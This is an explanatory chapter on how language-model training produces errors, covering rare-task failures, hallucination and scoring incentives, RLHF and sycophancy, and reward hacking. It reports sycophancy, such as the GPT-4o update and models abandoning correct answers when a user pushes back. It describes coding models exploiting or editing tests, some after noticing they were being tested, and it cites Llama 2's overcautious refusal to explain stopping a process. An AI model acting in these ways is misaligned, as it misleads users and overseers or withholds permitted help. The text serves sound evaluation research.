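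The most striking recent result on rare tasks comes from *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), which gave models 80 short programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of five obscure languages. GPT-5.4 solved 2.5% in Brainfuck, a language with eight commands, and 6.2% when it could see the result of running its program and try again. Python has about 340 times as many public code repositories as Brainfuck. But the inventors of the obscure languages made them awkward on purpose, so rarity accounts for only part of the drop, and nobody can say how much. The comparison between shifts of 13 and 12 separates rarity from difficulty much better, although the models it tested are old.

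### Shortcuts in tasks that need planning

Some failures that come from next-word training occur even when the task is not rare in the training data. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a task that models failed after training on 200,000 examples of it.

A more familiar criticism of language models is that small errors add up. If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that such a model may still have learned the task well, and that a program that checks its work and backtracks could correct its errors. They studied whether training might fail to teach the task at all.

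The suspected cause is how training scores an answer. In a method called teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of the answer from the correct tokens before it, even where it would have got those wrong itself. This reveals part of the answer, and a model can learn to rely on that part.

The test task is to find a path. Several separate paths lead out from one starting point, and the model has to write down the path that ends at a given goal. Suppose the start is 12, the goal is 22, and there are two paths, 12–5–31–8 and 12–40–17–22. The model sees the links in random order:

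17–22, 12–5, 31–8, 12–40, 5–31, 40–17

The right answer is 12, 40, 17, 22. A person would work back from the goal, 22, to 17, then 40, then 12. In training, though, the model has already seen the correct 40 when it predicts 17, so it only has to find the link that begins with 40. It can then predict 22 by finding the link that begins with 17. Only the step from 12 to 40 requires looking ahead.

The model soon learns the trick, and those tokens then provide no further training signal. This leaves only the single token 40 from which to learn the whole procedure of tracing back from the goal. One faulty step makes the result wrong, so the training signal doesn't show whether the model is getting closer. If there were ten possible operations at each of five steps, only one combination in 100,000 would work. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under certain assumptions, that the time needed to find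 the right combination grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Researchers trained two Transformers and a Mamba model on puzzles that required finding the path to a goal, until each model got all its training examples right. On new puzzles of the same kind, the models did no better than picking a path at random, which is right 50% of the time with two paths and 20% with five. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The models could learn the task when they had to write the path backwards from the goal.

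Researchers disagree about how much this failure shows about next-word training in general. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure but found that ordinary training succeeded in all 11 trials, even with five paths, when the links of each path stayed together and the question came before the links. The random layout of the input was therefore part of the problem. Other changes to training also help. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports perfect accuracy with five paths for a model that also learned to predict the order of later tokens. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), a model with ordinary next-token training still performed at chance, while models that do not have to write from left to right were nearly perfect,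 though their training was unstable.

These are mostly small models trained on one puzzle, and they had to name the first step at once. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that the reversed path would supply the missing working if it came before the answer, and a model that reasons first has room to write it. They also conjecture, but did not test, that the same shortcut leads to dull stories, in which the conflict comes first without a planned backstory and the ending is forced. The result is best read as a reason to be suspicious of output whose first words depend on something that has to be worked out later, such as a form that asks for a verdict before the reasons.

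### Three objections

People also do better on familiar material, and McCoy and colleagues cite evidence that people read probable sentences more easily. They believe people are less affected than models, but this is a guess, since they did not test people on their tasks. It is a reasonable guess, because someone who can decode a shift of 13 by counting letters can decode a shift of 12 the same way. Still, the similarity makes checks by office staff less reliable, because a tired reader may also see "changed" where the original had "chanted", and is then likely to miss the errors that the model is likely to make.

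The size of the measured gap also depends on how hard the test is. McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which models made mistakes, since nothing can be compared if every answer is right. The drop from 51% to 13% therefore doesn't show how large the effect is on invoices or meeting minutes, where it may be a fraction of a percentage point. Easy tests can understate the gap, as they did for o1, which scored about the same on common and rare tasks until the items got harder. Very hard tests can also hide a gap. Gemini 1.0 decoded none of the messages, probable or improbable, but that is little evidence that probability had no effect on it.

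The last objection is that a model that can run code need not decode anything itself. It can write a short program that shifts letters by any number and handles "chanted" and "changed" the same way. McCoy and colleagues noticed that a version of GPT-4 with this ability did much better on their tasks. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They let models edit files and run programs without limit. GPT-5.4 then solved 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, largely by writing Python programs that produced the Brainfuck code, which turned a rare task into a common one. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4 solved 29, and Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 64 to 27.

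This is a good solution for jobs that a program can do, if the model can use the tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same workspace but solved only 4 of the 80. Many office jobs, such as summarising a discharge letter, can't be done by a short program. In those jobs, the probabilities the model assigns to text still shape what it writes.

### Which cases to put in a test

The most useful cases to add to a test are those where the right answer is unusual. A hospital might include a patient who takes a drug weekly when most patients take it daily, and a law firm might include a contract that reverses the customary rule about who pays for repairs. The model may fluently give the daily dose or the customary rule instead, and a checker will find this error only by comparing the answer with the source.

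Tests for these errors are easiest to interpret in pairs. A tester can take an ordinary letter and change only "daily" to "weekly", much as McCoy and colleagues did with single words. If the tool handles the original correctly but not the altered version, neither the letter's length nor the difficulty of its language can explain the error. Instructions can be varied in the same way. An office that sorts its files by an unusual rule should test that rule, because a tool that sorts well alphabetically may still fail to follow it.

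A random sample will contain few of these cases. Suppose that 2% of letters are unusual, and that a tool handles 99% of ordinary letters correctly but only half of the unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 98%, but half of its errors fall on the unusual 2%. A random sample of 50 letters has a 36% chance of containing no unusual letters. The tester therefore has to select unusual cases deliberately and count their results separately, since including them in the overall figure would make the tool's accuracy look too low.

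Unusual cases also help people choose between tools. Sharma and colleagues compared six coding agents, which all scored between 73% and 80% on a well-known test of repairing Python software. Their scores on the obscure languages ranged from 11% to nearly 100%.

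## Why models guess when they do not know

A model that never learned a person's birthday will often give a date anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination. The word also covers statements that contradict a document in the prompt, such as a wrong dose in a summary. Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to two causes. Pretraining makes some false statements almost unavoidable, and developers later judge their models with tests that reward guessing. Three of the team's four members worked at OpenAI. The revised version of the team's paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes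 hallucinations* (2026), appeared in *Nature* and adds an experiment.

### Recognising valid statements and producing them

False statements in the training text are an obvious suspect. Kalai and colleagues assume that there are none and prove that errors still follow.

Their proof compares two jobs. The first is to produce statements, as a language model does. The second is to recognise them: a program sees a mixture, half of it valid statements from the training distribution and half of it errors picked at random, and labels each one "valid" or "error". A language model can do the second job too. If there are E possible errors, it labels a statement valid when it gives that statement a probability above 1/E. The theorem says that

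error rate ≥ 2 × mislabelling rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ (delta), measures calibration, or how well the model's probabilities match real frequencies. It is the difference between the share of training text above the 1/E threshold and the share of the model's output above it.

The proof treats the two kinds of mislabelling separately. Each error that the model labels valid makes up 1/(2E) of the mixture, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/E, more than twice that share. Valid statements that the model labels as errors make up a share b of the training text, and so b/2 of the mixture. At least b − δ of the model's output falls below the threshold. Valid statements below the threshold make up at most V/E of the model's output, because there are at most V of them and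 each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest of the output below the threshold is false. Adding the two parts gives the formula.

One example is a person whose birthday never appears in the training text, where such questions are always answered with a date. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the 1/364 threshold for labeling a response valid. It therefore labels every response an error, which mislabels the valid half of the mixture. By the theorem, its error rate is at least about 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

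A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem because such a model has a very large δ. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if too much or too little of the model's output lay above the threshold, scaling the probabilities above it by a single factor would lower the loss.

### Counting the facts that appear once

How often a model faces a question like this depends on how many facts its training text lacks. Alan Turing devised what is now called the Good-Turing estimate for problems of this kind. If we remove one of 1,000 birthday mentions at random, the other 999 lack that person's birthday only if it appeared once. So if 200 of the 1,000 mentions are about people who appear once, about 20% of new questions drawn in the same way will be about people who don't appear at all.

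Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower limit that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, N is the number of examples, and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The researchers summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That is approximately right for very large training sets. In this example, with δ at zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 18% for 100 million examples and 7.7% for a million, but no guarantee for ten thousand.

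This result uses the facts that appear once in the training data to estimate how many are missing from it. It does not claim that models get the facts they saw once wrong. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describes a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen, even once, and picks at random only for people it has never seen. Its error rate is still close to s.

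The theorem also assumes that the facts follow no pattern, so nobody could infer one from another, and that each fact can be written in only one way. It further assumes that people ask about a subject as often as the training text mentions it. Few offices meet this condition, because their questions concern their own clients and products. Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates when it is not met.

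Other false statements have other causes. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, as one would expect from the theorem, since capitals appear many times in any large collection. Books and articles also tend to appear many times, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. Mistakes in counting letters have a different cause. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it reads the word as a few tokens. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

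### Scores that never penalise a guess

The theorem does not rule out teaching a model to abstain in later training. Vempala (2025), one of the four researchers, said in a talk that such training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero. A database that returns stored answers to a fixed set of questions and "I don't know" to everything else already achieves this, but it is useless for most questions.

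The second half of the argument is that developers haven't got closer because most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 1% chance of being right is then worth 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points and a fair answer with factual errors 5 or 6.

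Scoring only accuracy hides how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini is more accurate by this measure, but very few employers would prefer it, because it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

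The remedy is an old one from school examinations. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2). An answer with an 80% chance of being right is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it pays to give it. At 60% it is worth −0.6, so it pays to abstain. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 to a penalty of 9.

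The confidence threshold can also be calculated from the harm of a wrong answer, which is more useful to someone choosing a model for a task. If a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a right one does good, both compared with no answer, the threshold should be L/(1 + L). If an office thinks a wrong dose does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, it should want the model to answer only when its confidence is above 95%.

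### Four models that knew the penalty

Earlier researchers had used penalties too, but mostly without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", in which the question states how the test scores errors and abstentions. They want established tests to adopt open rubrics because developers use those tests to choose models and give less attention to separate hallucination tests.

Their experiment tested whether open rubrics would make a developer more willing to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The method was a simple check in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The team ran four models on SimpleQA with and without the check, first with the plain questions and then with the scoring stated. Each cell below gives the result without the check, then with it. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published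 scores by subtraction.

| Model | Right, plain question | Wrong, plain question | Score when told to guess freely | Score when told of a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

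With plain questions, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three models and a third for Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who watched only accuracy would reject it. When the scoring was stated, the check raised every score. The gains in the "guess freely" column are less impressive than they look because they came from a different check. Abstaining would have been pointless there, so the model picked the better of its two answers.

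Stating the rule changed the models' behaviour even without the check. Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess, so it had been abstaining on some questions it could answer correctly. GPT-5-mini, given the same instruction in a separate run, overtook o4-mini, 21.8% to 20.2%. The four models in the table abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception.

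The four models did not abstain nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all of them scored below zero without the check, so a model that refused every question would have scored higher. Someone who writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" into a prompt can therefore expect fewer wrong answers, but can't assume that 90% of the remaining answers are correct.

### Whether the argument fits current products

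The theorem describes a model that answers from memory, but many products now search the web or a company's files. None of the three chatbots that invented titles for Kalai's dissertation had searched the web, and a search might well have found the real one. Kalai and colleagues reply that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing, and that searching doesn't prevent miscalculation. This defends their argument about scoring better than it defends the theorem, because the share of facts that appear once in the training text is a poor guide to how often a tool errs when it has retrieved the right document.

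The assumption about calibration is harder to check from outside. The preprint's main evidence is a pair of charts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which show that the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards. The charts cover four-option multiple-choice questions, which are very different from free text, and GPT-4 is an old model. The theorem needs only a weak form of calibration, at one threshold, and the argument about lowering the loss gives some reason to expect it. Even so, the limit applies to pretrained models, which customers almost never use. The theorem explains where a finished product's tendency to guess comes from, but not how much of that tendency remains.

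The claim about scoring is the one with practical consequences, and it is partly a prediction about how companies behave. GPT-5-mini is some evidence against the strong version of the claim, because OpenAI released it even though it abstained on most of SimpleQA and nearly every popular test still rewarded guessing. Kalai and colleagues concede that stating a penalty for wrong answers in a test is somewhat artificial, because users rarely state one.

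In November 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. It gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, on a scale from −100 to 100. The firm now counts the test towards its main index of model quality. According to the article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, only five models scored above zero early in 2026, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 13. By June, Claude Fable 5 had scored 40, mainly because it answered more questions correctly (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

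Some later models guessed more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Claude Opus 5 answered more readily when uncertain. In September, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of the questions right, against 65.4% for Fable 5, but answered 72.6% of the rest wrongly, against 63.6%. Fable 5.1 therefore gave 1.8 points more right answers and 1.8 points more wrong ones, which cancel out when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1.

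The hallucination rate of Google's models, by contrast, fell. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as the share of a model's responses, excluding correct ones, that are wrong answers rather than abstentions or partial answers. It was 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and is 4% for two versions of Gemini 4, on a revised set of questions described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. A developer can therefore change this behaviour greatly within about a year, though nobody has shown that the new scoring was the reason.

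### Reading error rates in late 2026

A low hallucination rate doesn't mean a model knows much, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, though its name suggests it is about the size of GPT-2. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67. It gets 79% of the questions right, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers about 9%.

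An advertisement could give the error rate in those results as 12% of all questions, 13% of the answers that are fully right or wrong, or 57% of the questions the model did not get right. Companies' own figures also need careful reading. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) used archived copies to show that OpenAI changed the hallucination rate in its September 2026 launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% within a few hours. The same edit lowered the figure for Astra's predecessor from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance.

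A buyer who has the shares of right and wrong answers can replace the published penalty with one that suits the job. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, Fable 5 scores about −1 and Fable 5.1 about −4, so the newer model is the worse choice even though their official scores are equal. Fable 5.2, tested on a harder set of questions, scores about 43 with that penalty and about −29 with a penalty of 9. Unless it abstained more when told the penalty, a buyer with stakes that high would be better off getting no answers from it to questions of this kind, or having a person check the doubtful ones.

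## What later training fixes and what new mismatches it adds

Later training rewards answers that people like or that pass a check. This brings a model closer to what its users want, but it also adds new errors.

### How ratings become a training signal

Developers usually ask raters to compare answers rather than score them, because most people can say which of two poems they prefer, but a score out of 100 for a poem means little. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers to each request. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

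Raters can't read every answer a model writes during training, so the developers train a second model, the reward model, to stand in for them. It reads a request and an answer and produces a single number, r. Training fits these numbers to the raters' choices through the formula

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. As in next-word training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the rater's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B.

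The language model then writes answers to new requests, and training adjusts it to increase

reward = r − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability that the model gives to its answer, and p_old is the probability it gave before this stage. The second term penalizes drift from the original model, and the developers choose its strength, β (beta). If β is 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as probable loses 0.3 points. The reward model learned from answers much like the original model's, so its scores are less reliable for very different text. Without the penalty, training can produce answers that score well but that no rater would like.

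Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a known formula for the best possible result of this training, which researchers call reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF:

p_new = p_old × e^(r/β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this ideal case, training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends on its score. If β is 0.1 and one answer scores 0.2 higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of 7.4.

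### The InstructGPT experiment

Ouyang and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration of this method in 2022. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions.

OpenAI hired the raters through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. They were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Most of the requests came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website, and the raters wrote the rest. About 46% of the requests asked for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions, 11% asked for ideas and only 4% asked for summaries. The evaluation used requests from customers whose data had not been used in training.

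GPT-3, the large model, had many abilities that a plain request did not bring out. The comparison mainly measured how much this bothered people; the small model had not learned more. Later training used less than 2% of the computing that went into pretraining the largest model. Besides improving manner, it reduced how often the model made up information in tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, with a rate of 21% for InstructGPT compared with 41% for GPT-3.

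Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, and the result was similar for requests that customers had written for GPT-3. But all these comparisons measured contractors' preferences, not whether the answers helped the customers who had sent the requests.

The first version of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The team recovered most of this loss by mixing next-word training on ordinary text into the last stage.

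### Where one measure stands in for another

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call the general problem "objective mismatch". Developers treat building a reward model, training a language model against it and evaluating the result as separate steps, and assume that success in one carries over to the next. The paper is a position paper without experiments, but the InstructGPT data show how badly that assumption can fail.

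The raters stood in for the users, but they had to guess what a customer meant and could not see where the answer would be used. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one rater. They also followed OpenAI's instructions to reward modesty about what one can know. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that these instructions partly caused such hedging.

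The reward model was in turn a proxy for the raters. It correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by raters whose data it had learned from and 70% of those made by other raters. Some of the errors reflect disagreement among the raters, but a reward model can also give higher scores for features that tend to accompany good answers, such as length or a safety warning. Training then produces more of those features. Lambert and Calandra give the example of Meta's Llama 2, which refused to explain how to "kill a Linux process", a routine way to stop a program.

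Developers may not know everything that their reward model favours. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) describes a method that approximates a reward model's scores with a short list of goals in plain language. The lists captured more than 90% of the reward. In a case study of safety training, the method revealed that the reward also favoured greater willingness to discuss illegal acts.

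Finally, developers use test scores as a proxy for usefulness. OpenAI also trained versions of GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, most of them easy to score automatically. Raters preferred InstructGPT to these versions in 78% and 79% of comparisons. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, whereas writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

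### Flattery

The best-documented error of this kind is flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. It includes agreeing with a user's mistake as well as praising bad work. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

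The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and released the update anyway. This is the company's own early assessment, and nobody outside the company could separate the effects of the changes.

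The raters here were the users, so hiring more representative raters would not have solved the problem. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found the same conflict in experiments. They gave 11 models posts from an online forum where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. They also had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. People who talked to the flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that model more and were more inclined to use it again.

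The evidence that preference training causes flattery is mixed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. The table shows how often the models agreed with an opinion the user stated, where 50% would be neutral.

| After this stage | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 71.4% | 71.6% | 72.1% |
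| Worked examples | 91.8% | 79.6% | 84.8% |
| Preference training | 91.8% | 81.8% | 92.0% |
| Released model | 91.7% | 93.5% | 93.5% |

Across this test and two others, preference training increased flattery in only four of nine comparisons. The largest increase in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions came after preference training, when its developers trained it on checkable answers. Human preferences may still have contributed, because many of the worked examples were written by larger models that had been through preference training.

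Human preferences are, on average, only weakly biased toward agreeable answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large sets of human choices. In the set with the strongest bias, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. Much of this agreement was harmless because the user was right. But in Chatbot Arena, one of the three sets, the gap rose to 23 percentage points when users made moral claims that the researchers' grading model judged invalid.

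An effect that is weak on average can be strong on particular requests. Shapira and colleagues used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had public reward models score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the one with the highest score, agreement with the user increased on those questions and decreased on the others.

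The formula for the ideal result shows how large the change can be. Suppose a model agrees with a mistake 20% of the time, β is 0.1 and agreement scores 0.2 higher than correction. Training would then raise its rate of agreement to 65%. If correction scored 0.2 higher instead, the rate would fall to 3%. The same training can therefore reduce flattery on one topic and increase it on another, which may be why studies of average effects disagree.

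Customers can also add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of about 7 percentage points across 14 models. A company that gives its assistant a description of each employee may get friendlier answers and fewer corrections.

### Answers that a program can check

Training doesn't need raters when a program can check the result, because it can favour the attempts that pass. The check costs little to run and stays consistent over many attempts. Persuasive writing doesn't affect it, so a long, confident proof with the wrong final answer gets no reward.

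This works best in mathematics and programming, where correct answers are easy to recognise even when hard to find. No program can tell whether a discharge letter emphasises the right things or a condolence letter has the right tone. Developers can use another model as the judge, but that brings back the problems of a reward model. Some of what a model learns from checkable problems carries over to other work, as o1's better results on rare tasks suggest, but training does not directly reward success at that work.

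A check also covers only part of the task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual setup for programming, in which the model receives a copy of a software project and a description of a fault, and the task counts as solved if the model's changes pass a set of hidden tests. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts any list, but the tests use only three lists. If the model has found out what those lists are, it can pass by writing a program that stores the three sorted versions. Researchers call this reward hacking.

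Reward hacking should be most common on hard problems. Suppose a model solves an easy problem honestly in 30% of attempts and exploits a weakness in the test in 0.1%. Training favours both kinds of attempt equally because both pass, but honest solutions still outnumber exploits by 300 to 1. The model may solve a hard problem honestly in only 0.01% of attempts and exploit the test in 0.1%. Exploits then make up ten of every eleven passing attempts, and training makes them the model's main way of handling such problems.

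*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models do this when they can use tools. The rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with GPT-4o at 0.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and o1 sometimes tried to succeed by changing a task's constraints, especially in the harder versions, as expected from the calculation above.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on checkable problems without first training it on worked examples. This may have contributed to its high exploit rate, but the models differ in too many ways to be sure. Models can get good results without exploits, since Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at 88.5% of the tasks and GPT-4o at 79.5%. An exploit rate of zero applies only to the weaknesses in the benchmark. In November 2026, *Coding or Cheating?* reported that frontier coding models still differed in whether, how often and how far they exploited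 tests. Some continued even after working out that they were in a test environment.

The same thing can happen in ordinary use. If a company accepts a program because its tests pass, but the model could read or edit those tests, the company has much less evidence that the program works than it appears to have.

### Telling inability from misdirected ability

When a tool gives a bad answer, its owner needs to know whether the model behind it could have given a good one. The 2021 paper on Codex, OpenAI's programming model, introduced a test for this. The researchers gave the model programming problems preceded by example programs, some correct and some with subtle bugs. The model wrote worse code after the buggy examples even though the problems were the same, so it was able to write better code than it did in those cases.

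Training on next-word prediction encourages a model to follow buggy code with more buggy code, because programmers who make mistakes in one function often make them in the next. Larger versions of Codex showed a larger gap in code quality between prompts with correct examples and prompts with buggy ones, probably because they were better at detecting the quality of the examples. Telling the model to write correct code helped only a little.

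The paper considered a model able to do a task if it succeeded with a different prompt or after a little further training, or if it succeeded at another task that requires the same ability. For a failure to count as an alignment failure, the model must also be able to distinguish situations in which users want different things.

An office can apply the same reasoning when a tool leaves a patient's penicillin allergy out of a summary. The tester can give the tool the same notes and ask it to list all allergies. If it reliably names penicillin, it can find the allergy, and the summary request didn't get the tool to report it. If it still misses the allergy after several rewordings, it may be unable to find it, though this is less certain because another wording might have worked. Each version of the request needs several cases, since a single right answer may be luck.

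Later training has made failures like Codex's rarer in some situations and created them in others. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly on its own. After the model answered, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Pretrained models gave up no more than about a fifth of their correct answers in most groups of questions. After later training, the released models gave up more than half of the answers they had held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly.

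A wrong suggestion did more damage. When the user replied "I think the answer is" and named a wrong option, the later-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions. When the same sentence came before the question, they followed it on 12% to 52%. The switches are alignment failures because the model had already answered correctly and the user gave no contrary evidence.

These rates come from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers also tested larger versions of two of them, with up to 72 billion parameters, and a suggestion placed before the question had a similar effect at every size. All the models answered with a single letter, so the rates may be very different in models that reason first. One model, Qwen2.5, changed only about a quarter of its most firmly held answers, so later training need not have this effect. A more recent model can still fail to use an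 ability. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, answered more trivia questions correctly when the prompt told it to guess.

The distinction affects which fix to try. Better instructions or a little fine-tuning may correct an alignment failure, but if the model can't do the task at all, more work on the prompt probably won't help.

### Whether next-word prediction still matters

The pretraining objective no longer describes what a finished product does, because developers now also train models on ratings and checks. A pure next-word predictor would not refuse, on safety grounds, to stop a Linux process, and InstructGPT showed that a small amount of later training can matter more to users than a hundredfold difference in model size. Some people go further and argue that next-word prediction has become irrelevant.

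But the effects of pretraining persist. Even after extensive training in reasoning, o1's accuracy was still affected by the probability of the right answer. Yao and colleagues also found that pretrained models trust some sources more than others, such as a professor over an unreliable stranger. They compared pretrained models with their released versions on ten such contrasts across several datasets, and the direction of the preference was the same in 196 of 200 cases.

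Others claim that later training only selects among abilities the model already has. The formula for the ideal result supports this because it multiplies the model's original probabilities, and a probability of zero stays zero. InstructGPT's skill with code is also consistent with this claim. GPT-3 could already answer one question about a program correctly about half the time, and InstructGPT answered such questions more reliably even though code was rare in its later training.

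The word "only" is too strong, however. If a model gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it solves the problem 36% of the time. For anyone using the model this is a new ability, even if one could say that training merely selected solutions that were already possible.

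The formula also treats each request separately, whereas real training changes parameters that affect every request. Practice on easy problems can therefore lead the model to try solutions to harder problems that it would almost never have tried before, and further training can then reinforce those solutions. Worked examples don't depend on the model's own attempts, so they can raise the probability of answers the model would never have produced, including facts missing from its pretraining text.

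"Selection" is therefore a fair description of a single round of training on ratings with a strong penalty for drift, as in InstructGPT, but a poor one of long training on checkable problems, where many small improvements can build on one another. A customer can't predict which errors to expect from either claim, because a finished model can both favour the usual dose over the unusual one and agree with a doctor who has misread the dose.

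## What benchmark scores and first impressions leave out

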